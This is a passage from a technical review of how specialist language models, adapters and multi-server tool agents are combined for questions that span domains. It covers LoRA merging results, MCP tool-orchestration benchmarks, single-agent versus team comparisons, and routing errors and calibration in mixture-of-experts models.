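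Training separate adapters on other combinations didn't help with a new one. Chen and colleagues combined five adapters for single relations with five for two-hop relations, then tested a pair of relations that none of the two-hop adapters covered. The best result was 21.1%, with the largest model, and most were below 5%. Practice on other combinations did help in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, but in that study a single model learned both the skills and the combinations.

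### A mathematics adapter and a code adapter

An earlier experiment gave a much more encouraging result. In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one adapter for Llama-7B on mathematics problems and another on programming, then tested them together on GSM-Hard. This set contains 1,319 school word problems with large numbers, such as one about a robe that takes 2,287,720 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. The model writes a short Python program and a computer runs it, so the model has to understand the problem and write working code but doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

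Their method, CAT, gives each adapter its own weight in each layer:

ΔWˡ = α₁ˡ B₁ˡA₁ˡ + α₂ˡ B₂ˡA₂ˡ

Here l is the layer, and each α lies between 0 and 1. The researchers froze the adapters and learned only these weights, in one pass over about 5% of the mathematics and programming data. The weights then stay fixed for every input, unlike the blends that change with each query. Equal weights of 0.5 gave clearly worse results.

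The sample contained no word problems solved by programs, but the prompts began with eight worked examples of such problems. These examples showed the model how to combine the two skills before it answered.

Su, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference*, repeated the experiment with other merging methods. Their own method groups similar training texts to make better adapters, then merges the adapters by a technique called CP decomposition. For the word problems they used only the merging part, with one mathematics adapter and one code adapter. CP decomposition stacks the adapters' updates and approximates all of them with one shared set of rank-one pieces:

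Δᵢ ≈ Σᵣ aᵢᵣ bᵣcᵣᵀ

Here Δᵢ is the update of adapter i, and aᵢᵣ is the amount of piece r that it uses. The method merges the adapters by adding up these amounts for each piece. This is meant to store what the adapters have in common only once, so that they interfere less.

| System | Prabhakar and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Code adapter | 8.0% | 8.0% |
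| Mathematics adapter | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| One adapter trained on both datasets | 18.8% | 13.5% |
| Best merged adapters | 21.1% (CAT) | 15.7% (CP) |

In both experiments, the best merge beat an adapter trained on the two datasets together. Separate training was therefore no handicap on this task.

Prabhakar and colleagues also argue that the merged model solved problems that neither adapter could solve alone. The base model solved 5.9% of the problems. The mathematics adapter added 8.3 percentage points to that score and the code adapter added 2.1, so the two adapters used separately could have solved at most 16.3% between them. The merged model solved 21.1%, and they attribute at least 4.8 percentage points of that to combining the skills.

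This calculation assumes that neither adapter lost any problem the base model had solved, as a footnote in the paper explains. Without that assumption, the two adapters could have solved up to 14.2 + 8.0 = 22.2% of the problems between them, more than the merged model's 21.1%. Comparing the lists of solved problems would show whether the merged model solved more than the two adapters did between them. In the replication, the same calculation gives a limit of 15.4%. CP merging exceeded it by about four problems, and every other merging method fell short. The researchers also tried different numbers of pieces on the same problems, with accuracies from 12% upwards, so a margin of four problems is very weak evidence.

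Su and colleagues' counts of invalid programs show more clearly what each adapter contributes. The mathematics adapter wrote 562 invalid programs, the code adapter 159 and the CP merge 201. Among valid programs, about 20% of the mathematics adapter's were correct, 9% of the code adapter's and 19% of the merged model's. The merged model was therefore nearly as reliable as the code adapter at writing programs that run, and its valid programs were correct nearly as often as the mathematics adapter's. The comparison is rough, because the mathematics adapter may have written valid programs mostly for easier problems. The merged model still seems to combine the two adapters' skills, though one of those skills is largely producing the right kind of output.

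Chen and colleagues object that GSM-Hard changes the numbers in problems but not their form. They merged an adapter trained on ordinary word problems with one trained on problems that have an extra condition, and tested the result on problems with two extra conditions. Averaging the adapters raised a small general model's score from 5% to 10%, but lowered that of a mathematics model with seven billion parameters from 68% to 34%. The adapters had learned from solutions in plain language. After the merge, a smaller mathematics model stopped using code, which it had used in 12% of answers, and the share of its answers with calculation errors rose from 29% to 56%. Merging can therefore damage a good base model, but the test is weak evidence about combining two domains because both adapters had learned the same skill at different levels of difficulty.

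Prabhakar and colleagues report that when they merged adapters for three different prompt formats, every merging method did worse than training on all three formats together.

### Linking two models by attention

Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmented LLMs*, joined two complete models without changing or averaging their weights. In their system, CALM, a small specialist and a larger general model read the same input, and new trained connections carry information from the specialist to the general model. The connections start from every fourth layer of the specialist:

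1. A learned matrix converts the specialist's internal states to the size that the general model uses.
2. An attention step lets each token in the general model draw on those states, in the same way that tokens in an ordinary model draw on one another.
3. The general model adds the result to its own state and continues to its next layer.

In the simplest test, the specialist had memorised 25,000 arbitrary pairs, each a short string and a number. The general model could do arithmetic but didn't know the pairs. The combined model had to work out sums written with the strings in place of the numbers.

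| Task | Specialist | General model | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace strings with numbers | 98.1% | 0.0% | 92.9% |
| Arithmetic with ordinary numbers | 4.2% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| Arithmetic with strings | 0.7% | 0.0% | 84.3% |

Both models fail the last task when used alone. The examples used to train the connections covered only 20% of the strings, so the connections had learned a general way to fetch a number from the specialist. The score is higher than the 72% expected from multiplying the two separate accuracies.

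The paper is unclear about how much the connections were trained on the joint task. One passage describes the training examples as sums written with strings, while another describes them as replacing strings with numbers. Training on sums would help explain why CALM did better with strings than with ordinary numbers.

The benefit was smaller on more realistic tasks. Bansal and colleagues connected a specialist in rarely written languages to a general model and tested the combined system, CALM, on school mathematics in 25 of those languages. CALM averaged 21.4%. Replacing the specialist with an untrained network lowered this to 17.8%, so the specialist contributed. But an adapter trained on the same small sample, with no specialist, scored 20.9%.

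### Procedures and facts

The successful merges mostly involve procedures, such as writing a program, while the marriage and residence adapters hold facts. *LatentSkill* (2026) later reported another positive result with procedures, using adapters for an agent that carries out tasks in a simulated household. Adding a skill called "Pick" to one called "Look" raised successes on Look tasks from 21 to 25 out of 31, without losing any earlier success. This is encouraging, but four extra successes are not much evidence. The merge worked best when it included the advice common to both skills only once.

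The distinction between procedures and facts is only a partial explanation, however. The numbers in CALM's specialist are facts, and the general model could use them. Shi's models could also use new facts once training had changed the right internal state.

A better explanation may be that combining specialists is harder when one has to wait for the other's result. When a model writes a program to solve a word problem, it uses mathematics and coding skills together on the same line, and any intermediate result appears in the program. CALM's specialist can look up every string immediately because all of them are in the question. But the residence adapter needs a name that isn't in the question, and it does well only when the model writes that name down. If so, the pharmacist is more likely to get a correct answer from a system that first writes out what a glucose monitor does and then applies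 the tax rule.

### Practice on the joint task

Most of the successes also involved training on, or examples of, the two skills used together. The bridge contained worked two-step answers, the word-problem prompts contained eight solved examples, and CALM's connections were trained on examples meant to represent the joint task.

Training on joint examples isn't enough if it can adjust very little. Chen and colleagues used half of the two-hop questions to learn CAT's weights. CAT then scored 21% on the other half, compared with about 4% or less for methods without such training. The theorem may explain why the gain was modest, since the weights can only scale each adapter's contribution. CALM's attention step can instead fetch different information for each token.

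*New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) proposes something in between, a small learned matrix G placed between the stacked parts of the frozen adapters:

ΔW = B G A

If G only rescales each adapter, this is the same as CAT. G's other entries let a pattern that one adapter detects trigger another adapter's output. But the method still can't look up a name in the same layer that produces it.

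Joint examples are not always necessary, because Shi's method used none. The bridge for other pairs of relations also shows that practice needn't cover the exact combination in the test. This helps builders, because a few hundred worked answers that combine law with some other subject may be easier to find than answers on both medical devices and sales tax.

### What the base model already knew

A model can combine two facts only if both are still usable after the specialists that hold them are merged. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter per document on material that the base model mostly didn't know, such as company earnings reports. For each question, they retrieved several documents and averaged their adapters. With one adapter, the model answered 34.5% of the questions about earnings reports. With three, it answered 4.9%,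 barely more than the 2.9% it scored with no document. Neither more elaborate merging methods nor larger adapters improved the results significantly.

Each question needed only one document, so this test measures interference, not whether the model can combine facts. One alternative that held up stores each document as a compressed set of internal states, which the model reads through attention, and places several of these sets side by side. On questions about patient records, its accuracy rose from 70.8% with one retrieved document to 83.2% with ten. As in CALM, attention lets the model select what is relevant from each source, whereas averaging weakens all of them. *Latent Merger* (2026) proposes another way to avoid averaging finished adapters. It uses a network that generates an adapter from each document, and merges the network's intermediate representations before the network produces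 any weights.

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, studied what makes an adapter robust to merging. They trained 824 adapters, each to correct one factual error of a small Llama model, and kept the 639 that worked. They repeatedly merged each one with random others and recorded how often its answer stayed correct. Answers tended to stay correct when the base model had already given the right answer nearly as much probability as its top answer. A test on 81 language tasks gave a similar result. The size of the weights and the difficulty of the training text predicted much less. The most robust adapters stayed robust whichever others the researchers merged them with.

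This fits the better results for familiar names. It also helps explain why published merges often look successful, since many strengthen skills that the base model partly has. The correlation doesn't prove that prior knowledge is the cause. Knowing the specialist's facts beforehand isn't essential, because CALM's general model knew none of the 25,000 pairs. Prior knowledge seems to matter most when the system merges weights, and less when one model reads the other's internal states.

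Testing whether two specialists' knowledge can be combined requires care when both hold unfamiliar facts. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) describes an attempt with a separate adapter for each entity in a film database. Many of the two-hop questions, such as which films share a director with a given film, needed facts that neither of the two chosen adapters held. The model failed even with both entities' facts in its prompt, so the test couldn't show whether the adapters' knowledge could be combined.

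## Agents whose tools or sub-agents belong to different domains

The marriage and residence adapters worked together only after they were trained to write down the spouse's name before looking up the home. A system of agents can write out intermediate results like this without special training, because its parts communicate in text. After a medical sub-agent writes that a glucose monitor requires a prescription, a tax sub-agent can read that and apply the right rule.

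These sub-agents are specialists in a weaker sense than adapters or domain-trained models. A builder usually makes a "tax agent" by giving a general model a prompt about tax and access to a tax database. The underlying model was still trained on text about glucose monitors, and it may be the same model that runs the medical agent. Such a sub-agent is narrow in its tools, its prompt and whatever the coordinator tells it, but its knowledge is as broad as the general model's. So it's mostly untrue here that each specialist is competent in one domain and little else. The tax agent's problem is that it can't open the register of medical devices, so it can only answer from what the model learned in training, and a guess made that way reads much like the result of a lookup.

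### Tools on separate servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of related tools, such as place search and route planning on a map service, and describes each tool's name, purpose and inputs in a standard format. The host, which is the application that runs the language model, connects to one or more servers. The model uses these descriptions to request a tool call, the server runs it, and the host adds the result to the model's context.

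*HTN Planning as a Coordination Layer for Multi-Server MCP Tool Orchestration* (Jacopin, Jacopin and Takahashi, 2026) points out that MCP isolates servers from one another. A server can't call a tool on another server, so only the host can carry a result between them. Each server usually covers one subject, so servers roughly correspond to domains. But two servers may cover the same subject, so a task that needs both doesn't necessarily span domains.

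### One question in four steps

Suppose the pharmacist asks what to charge for the glucose monitor, tax included, in a state that exempts devices sold only on prescription. The system has four servers: a drug database, a register of medical devices, a tax database and the shop's price list. A coordinating agent must complete four steps to answer, and each can fail.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
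|---|---|---|
| Split the task | The coordinator recognises that the tax rule depends on the device's status | It treats the two lookups as unrelated and runs them at the same time |
| Choose tools or sub-agents | It uses the device register, the tax database and the price list | It searches the drug database because of the word "glucose" |
| Pass results on | The medical sub-agent reports that the monitor requires a prescription, and the coordinator puts this in the tax query | The report explains what the monitor measures and leaves out the prescription |
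| Assemble the answer | The coordinator gives the shelf price with no tax | It adds the standard rate anyway, or explains the exemption and forgets the price |

If each of four steps succeeds 90% of the time, errors are independent and nothing repairs them, the whole task succeeds 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. Without independence, the success rate can range from 60%, if no two errors ever fall on the same task, to 90%, if all four steps always fail on the same tasks.

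Repair makes more difference. If the agent notices and corrects a share d of its errors, a step with success rate p ends up right with probability

p + (1 − p)d

With p = 0.9 and d = 0.5, each step succeeds 95% of the time and the task 81% of the time. With d = 0.9, the task succeeds 96% of the time. A chain of fairly unreliable steps can therefore be reliable as a whole if the errors are of a kind the agent can notice.

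Measured success rates fall as chains of tool calls get longer. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) reports 39% accuracy on tasks with the shortest chains and 13% on those with the longest. Ten extra steps, each with a 90% chance of success, would cause about the same fall, although the tasks with long chains may also contain harder steps.

### Which errors an agent repairs

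In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a chain of arithmetic steps that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to carry out, with 30 runs for each type of fault. They then reworded the same calculation as a loan application passing through four roles, from intake officer to approval manager. The table shows how often the final answer was still right.

| Planted fault | Arithmetic | Loan application |
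|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains corrupted information | 0% | 0% |
| Sub-agents report conflicting results | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts prematurely | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed in the arithmetic version, the model did the sum itself, which is an advantage of building sub-agents on a general model. But it couldn't work around the last three faults this way, and retrying didn't help because the faults persisted. Two other Claude models showed much the same pattern, except that Opus 4.8 recovered from conflicting results in 10% of runs.

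The missing prescription is the kind of fault that the model never repaired. An agent can see from an error message that something is wrong, but not from a fluent report that omits one fact. Suppose that four in ten errors at each step produce an error message, and that the agent repairs all of these but no others. Each step then succeeds 94% of the time, and the pharmacist's task succeeds 78% of the time.

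Chen and colleagues also found that a fault in the first stage corrupted an average of 0.9 later stages in three-stage pipelines and 4.7 in seven-stage pipelines. They acknowledge that much of this follows from the design. Each stage in their chain uses the number from the stage before, so an unnoticed error makes every later result wrong. In the pharmacist's task, an error about the prescription would make the tax wrong but wouldn't affect the shelf price.

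Misrouting can also go unnoticed, since an agent with the wrong tools usually still produces a plausible answer. The same benchmark has 26 requests for which a router must choose between calling a tool, running code, splitting up the task and reasoning alone. A router that matched keywords and labels was right on all 16 requests whose labels fitted their content, but on none of the 10 whose labels were missing or misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on all 26. A simple program that compared the words of the full description with a fixed text for each route was right on 24, which suggests that using the whole request matters more here than having a language model interpret it. The researchers wrote the 10 difficult cases to defeat keyword matching, and the routers chose between methods rather than domains, but the result resembles the difficulty that adapter routers had with queries that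 don't name their domain.

### Finding tools among hundreds of servers

*ETOM* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested tool choice on a larger scale, with 2,075 tasks in five levels and 2,375 tools on 491 real servers. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 with two search methods. Flat search looks through all the tools at once, while hierarchical search picks a server first and then a tool on that server.

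| Level | Flat search | Hierarchical search |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One tool, requested fairly directly | 69.9% | 63.4% |
| 2. One tool, where several look suitable | 49.0% | 31.8% |
| 3. A chain of tools on one server | 82.6% | 53.1% |
| 4. A chain across several servers | 55.1% | 34.2% |
| 5. A request that no tool can meet | 81.3% | 80.3% |

The scores are not directly comparable across all levels, because levels 1, 2 and 5 count only exact matches, while levels 3 and 4 use the F1 score, which gives partial credit. An agent that gets three of four tools right scores 75% on F1 but zero on exact match. A higher score on level 3 than on level 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that level 3 is easier. The difference in metrics doesn't explain the drop from level 1 to level 4, which would be larger if level 4 also counted only exact matches.

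Levels 3 and 4 give the cleanest comparison. With flat search, all seven models lost between 24 and 32 points when the chain crossed servers. Level 4 chains are also longer, averaging 3.8 steps instead of 2.9, but the extra length seems to explain little of the drop. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, F1 at level 3 fell from 70.2% on two-step tasks to 43.1% on seven-step tasks, or about 5 points per extra step, compared with a 32-point drop between the levels. A more likely reason is that the search has to succeed nearly four times, in unrelated parts of the catalogue. Dong and colleagues also examined failed attempts and found that agents often lost intermediate results or the user's conditions when moving between servers, which corresponds to the third step in the pharmacist's task. The benchmark simulates the tools' outputs, so its scores measure planning and tool choice but not failures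 of the tools themselves.

Hierarchical search was up to 5.8 times as fast as flat search, but it scored lower with every model at levels 2, 3 and 4. If it picks the wrong server, the right tool is no longer among the options. Flat search also rewrites queries and re-ranks the results, so the hierarchy may not account for the whole difference. A hybrid that filtered by server and then used flat search on the remaining tools gives a better idea of the hierarchy's effect. With Qwen3-4B, the hybrid had the best level 2 score of any system (60.2%), but at level 4 it scored 26.8%, compared with 37.5% for flat search alone. Filtering by server first seems to help when one tool is enough and to hurt when the task needs several servers. A coordinator that picks a sub-agent before looking at any tools limits its options in much the same way.

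Giving one agent every tool can also make it less successful. In most of its tests, *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) connected only the servers that a task needed, but it repeated some tests with seven servers and 94 tools connected, most of them irrelevant. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on navigation tasks fell from 22.2% to 11.1%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 23.1% to 15.4% on browser tasks and from 40% to 35% on financial ones. These drops amount to only five, three and two fewer successes, but they are all in the same direction. Each added domain may make an agent slightly worse at the existing ones, even on requests that stay within one domain.

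### Tasks that need one, two or three servers

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) has 56 tasks that need one server, 30 that need two and 18 that need three. In one three-server task, the agent must plan a week of hiking and camping that starts and ends in Denver. It must find the parks, work out the driving times between them, and change the plan if a day has more than a 50% chance of rain. Every task comes with ten irrelevant servers. A language model scores the results from 0 to 1. The table combines the tasks with two and three servers.

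| Model (tested in 2025) | One server | Two or three servers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.749 | 0.750 |
| o3 | 0.720 | 0.710 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.684 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.702 | 0.649 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.590 | 0.520 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.438 | 0.415 |

Eighteen of the 20 models scored lower with several servers, but none lost more than 0.07. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that weaker models deteriorate noticeably while strong ones stay stable is only roughly right. Qwen3-235B, which they count as stable, lost more than twice as much as the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

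The paper also attributes the decline mainly to planning, meaning the order of dependent steps and the use of parallel calls, but its detailed scores suggest that needing several servers hurt tool choice more than planning. Llama-3.1-8B's score for respecting dependencies barely changed (0.224 to 0.217), while its score for choosing suitable tools fell from 0.377 to 0.321. All 20 models did worse at choosing tools when a task needed several servers, including GPT-5, whose score for dependencies rose.

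The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest scores, for 20 models on 1,000 tasks written by people, 98.6% of which need at least two servers. Meta's Muse Spark passed 82.2% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 78.2%. The weakest model passed 40.2%. An answer passes if it scores at least 75% on a list of facts, so it can still lack one or two of them.

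A correct solution takes about ten tool calls on average. If every call had to succeed, a pass rate of 82% would mean that each call succeeded about 98% of the time, after any repairs. Crossing servers is no longer a barrier in itself for the best models. But the set has too few single-server tasks to provide a baseline, so the scores can't be used to measure a composition gap.

Across all 20 models, only 9% of failures came from choosing the wrong tool, although each task offered about 11 irrelevant tools along with the four it needed. Stopping too early accounted for 18.7%, misunderstanding the task for 15.1% and combining the results wrongly for 12.0%. These shares vary by model. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped too early in 36.3% of its failures and Opus 4.7 in only 3.8%, but the share of failures from the last step, combining the results, rose from 8.7% to 25.0%.

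Some models failed without using their tools. OpenAI's o3 Pro made no tool call in 40.1% of its failures, although the tasks require outside evidence. This is the risk of giving a narrow role to a model with broad knowledge, because it can try to answer from what it already knows, while a model that knew nothing about the subject would have little choice but to look it up.

### Plans made in advance

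Most agents choose each tool call after reading the result of the last one. A builder can instead fix the whole chain beforehand, which removes many chances to lose information between steps. Jacopin and colleagues did this to search for drug targets across eight biological databases. A planning program without a language model produces the list of steps, and a template copies each result into the later steps that need it. The first database returns an identifier for the disease, a second query uses it to find a gene, and the next database gives the gene's protein identifier, which the system uses to look up structures and compounds. The whole search takes two language model calls, whereas choosing step by step would take nine.

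The same plan ran to completion on live databases in all three attempts, which shows that the handoffs are reproducible, but the researchers didn't compare the answers with those of an ordinary agent. A template also copies whatever it finds, even if it's wrong. In their example, it takes the disease identifier from the first search result, so if that result is for the wrong disease, all the remaining steps will use the wrong identifier.

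In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) let the language model make the plan by writing one program that calls all the tools. They compared this with step-by-step calls on 34 MCP-Bench tasks, using GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4.1. On tasks with one or two servers, the two methods had similar median scores, and the program used far fewer tokens. On some of the four tasks with three servers, the program did worse, typically because the model had made a mistake in planning the whole task, such as leaving out a conditional branch. An agent that works step by step can notice such a mistake and revise its plan. Four tasks are too few to show how often this matters, but the pharmacist's question has such a branch, because the tax depends on the device's entry in the register.

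### One agent or a team

The builder of a system that covers several domains can give all the tools to one agent or divide them among a team of agents. A team nearly always uses more computation, so a fair comparison has to hold computation fixed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the largest such comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and maximum total number of iterations. The table shows average success for nine models from 2025, ranging from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

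| Tasks | Single agent | Team with a coordinator | Team of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | about 62% | 66.4% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Teams of agents did much better than a single agent on financial analysis, where they could follow several lines of research in parallel, but much worse on crafting, where each move depends on the one before. A single agent built a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although the first two jobs didn't need separate agents. Most teams also did slightly worse than the single agent on software repair and command-line tasks.

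Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, although the team of peers gained a little on office work, where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time. Dividing the work did more harm on tasks with many tools, which they attribute to each agent having a smaller share of the budget. Cross-domain tasks usually need more tools, so dividing them may do more harm too.

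The study's error multipliers, 17.2 for teams whose members never communicate and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator, estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

The budgets were also less equal than they sound. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, an October 2026 paper that imposes a token limit on every task, notes that single agents in the earlier study averaged 7.2 turns, while teams with a coordinator averaged 27.7. Some of the teams' gain on financial analysis may therefore come from doing more work. On crafting, the teams did worse even though they had extra turns there too. Limiting total tokens wouldn't obviously be fairer. In the newer study's pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote, so a limit on the total would mostly penalise teams for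 giving several agents the same instructions.

Kim and colleagues varied how agents communicate but not what they specialise in, and every agent had the same tools. Their results therefore don't show whether restricting each agent to one domain helps or hurts, which is their main limitation for cross-domain inputs. The results do suggest that a team should do well when the parts of a question are independent, such as the rules on glucose monitors in five different states, and badly when one part can't be answered until another has been. The pharmacist's question is mostly of the second kind.

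### Specialist advice on exam questions

*MirrorMind* (2025) offers a more direct case for teams of specialists. The researchers selected questions from Humanity's Last Exam that touch on two or more of six fields, such as physics and chemistry. For each question, the system works as follows:

1. A coordinator identifies the fields and a few keywords in each.
2. It looks the keywords up in a map of scientific concepts and finds researchers who have published on them.
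3. For each researcher, an agent reads that person's most relevant papers and writes a plan for approaching the question.
4. The coordinator merges the plans into one, and a separate general model, Tongyi DeepResearch, receives it along with the question and writes the answer.

One question was about the magnetic field at the nucleus of an iron atom in different compounds. Without a plan, the model reasoned from the atom's oxidation state alone and chose the wrong answer. The merged plan combined the chemistry of the compounds with the physics of how electrons orbit in molecules of each shape, and the model answered correctly.

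Accuracy on 50 questions rose from 6% to 12%, or from three correct answers to six. Even if the system kept all three original successes and added three more, a difference at least this lopsided would occur by chance one time in four. The baseline also received no plan and none of the papers, and the team made many more model calls. A single agent with the same papers and number of calls might have done as well.

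The specialists here are also general models. All of them were GPT-4o mini, and a chemist differed from a physicist only in the material it was given to read. One model then wrote the whole answer with all their advice in its prompt. The experiment therefore weakly supports collecting material from several fields before answering. It avoids the handoff that causes trouble elsewhere, because no specialist had to wait for another to finish part of the answer.

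## Misplaced confidence, detection and fallback when no specialist fits

Gathering advice from several fields helps only if the system recognises which fields a question needs. If it misjudges this and gives a wrong answer, its usual confident tone can do more harm than a hesitant one, because it gives the user no reason to check. Mars argues that modular systems tend to produce confident wrong answers, and calls this failure "transitive expert error".

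### Transitive expert error

The hypothesis describes a chain of events:

1. An input shares vocabulary with a specialist's domain, but the correct answer depends on different causes.
2. The router compares words and their representations, so it picks that specialist.
3. The text resembles the specialist's training data, so the specialist answers with its usual fluency, terminology and confidence.
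4. Training doesn't correct the error, because few of the people who rate answers know both domains, and an expert tone tends to earn good ratings.

If this is right, errors should gather at the borders between neighbouring domains instead of spreading evenly.

Mars predicts that misrouting and coverage gaps will produce different patterns of routing scores. In misrouting, a single specialist runs with a high score and answers a question outside its subject. In a coverage gap, every specialist scores low, and the router picks the least unsuitable one because its weights must sum to 1. For example, a question about how a market platform gains value as more people join mentions connections and network effects, so it might go to a specialist in computer networks or graph theory, though neither has learned how buyers and sellers behave.

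The boldest prediction is that a specialist will do worse at such a border than a novice, because the specialist applies the wrong pattern while the novice has none to apply and proceeds carefully. Mars supports this with psychology research, including experiments in which people trained on one task did worse on a second task than people with no training. But the second task had a similar structure to the first and looked different, whereas the hypothesis is about problems that look similar and have a different structure. The paper reports no experiments of its own, so evidence about AI systems has to come from studies with other aims.

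### Specialists and novices

The closest thing to a novice in these systems is the model before specialist training. Specialists can do much worse than this novice, as FlexOlmo's code specialist did on general questions and Shekar and Krishnan's adapter for long explanations did on science questions. But the code specialist had lost general ability and the adapter's trouble was largely with format, so neither result needs a misleading resemblance between domains to explain it. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' mathematics specialist is also a clear counterexample, because it was better at coding than its starting model.

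Some evidence from image recognition goes against the prediction. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested them on a held-out domain. A plain network averaged 61.9% accuracy over four benchmarks. Three earlier mixture-of-experts designs with the same underlying network averaged 62.3% to 64.2%, and Nguyen and colleagues' own design averaged 66.2%. Dividing the work among experts evidently didn't make these classifiers worse than a generalist on unfamiliar domains. But the correct label for an object, such as a dog, is the same in a cartoon as in a photograph, so this test contains no misleading resemblance like the one in Mars's "net" example.

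### What happens when the wrong experts run

In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) directly measured the effect of misrouting in small MoE language models with 32 experts per layer. They ranked the experts for each token by routing probability, replaced the top-ranked experts with ones from the middle of the ranking, and measured the loss on text from six domains.

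| Training method | Loss with the usual experts | Loss with middle-ranked experts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.187 | 7.249 |
| Robust | 3.182 | 7.071 |

A model with a loss of 3.187 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 24. At a loss of 7.249, the probability is about 1 in 1,400. The choice of experts therefore matters a great deal, at least when it is wrong for every token. Real misrouting is probably milder. Teng and colleagues call the middle-ranked experts plausible choices, but a router misled by one word would be more likely to pick a high-ranking expert for a few tokens.

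The loss also can't show whether the model became confidently wrong or just uncertain, because the correct token gets a low probability in both cases. The probe supports the claim that wrong experts do damage, but it doesn't show whether that damage is hard to detect.

The robust method tries to strengthen weak experts. For each expert i, it computes ℓᵢ, an average of the loss on the tokens the expert processes, weighted by how much the expert contributed to each. Training then minimises

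Σᵢ μᵢ ℓᵢ, where μ ← softmax(μ + ηℓ)

so that experts with a high loss get a larger weight μᵢ. This reduced the damage from misrouting by only 4.3%, from an increase of 4.06 to one of 3.89. It isn't obvious that the reweighting caused even that. In the best small model η was 0.001, and with so small a value the weights stay nearly equal unless the values of ℓ differ by a hundred or more.

The method also did not lower the loss on unfamiliar material. On 60,000 examples from benchmarks outside the training data, the average loss was 3.151 with standard training and 3.157 with robust training. Only the differences between experts shrank, with the range falling from 1.018 to 0.947. Teng and colleagues suppose that rarely chosen experts are undertrained, but in the standard model the least-used group had a lower loss than the most-used group (3.072 against 3.176), which may be because those experts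 receive easier tokens.

### Signs of doubt in the router

In *Variational Routing*, Li and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned three MoE models on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and measured their calibration error, the average gap between the probability a model gives its answers and the share that are correct. One model, Granite, answered 74.6% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 25.2 percentage points. If all of that was overconfidence, Granite gave its answers an average probability of nearly 100%. The other two had calibration errors of 12.7 and 16.8 points.

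This result fits the idea of a specialist that answers confidently whether it is right or wrong. However, the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the overconfidence appeared within a domain, and the result is not evidence that borders between domains cause it.

An ordinary router gives each expert one fixed score per token. Li and Wicker replaced it with a range of possible scores:

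score = usual score + correction + random variation

A small added network predicts the correction and the amount of variation for each token. The router draws several sets of scores, averages the resulting weights and picks experts as usual. Granite's calibration error fell to 1.5 points, with accuracy almost unchanged at 74.0%. Randomly switching off parts of the router, an older and simpler method, brought the error down to 3.7 points, so much of the benefit may come from adding randomness of any kind.

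High predicted variation in the router's scores can also be a sign that the input may be unlike the training data. To test this, Li and Wicker mixed OpenBookQA questions with questions from other sources and checked whether the variation was higher for the unfamiliar ones. They report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar question gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

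The table compares the variation with the entropy of the router's weights, a warning sign that an ordinary router can already provide. The entropy is high when the router spreads its weight over many experts.

| Unfamiliar questions | Ordinary router (entropy) | Variational router (variation) |
|---|---|---|
| School science, easier set (near) | 0.612 | 0.609 |
| School science, harder set (near) | 0.633 | 0.709 |
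| Medicine (far) | 0.679 | 0.844 |
| Law (far) | 0.683 | 0.834 |

Detectors catch distant subjects fairly easily, but not neighbouring ones. Suppose the warning scores for familiar and unfamiliar questions follow two bell curves of equal width. To catch 80% of the unfamiliar questions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.84 would also flag about 29% of the familiar ones, while a detector at 0.61 would flag about 67%, which makes it useless in practice. This pattern agrees with Mars, who expects detection to fail mainly on inputs close to a familiar domain. However, the ordinary router's weights carry some information about unfamiliar subjects, so its confidence depends on the domain slightly more than the hypothesis suggests.

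Li and Wicker credit the improvement partly to modelling correlations between experts. But their warning score is the sum of the individual experts' variances, which leaves out correlations. Correlations could affect the score only indirectly, by changing what the added network learns.

### Consulting more experts when the router is unsure

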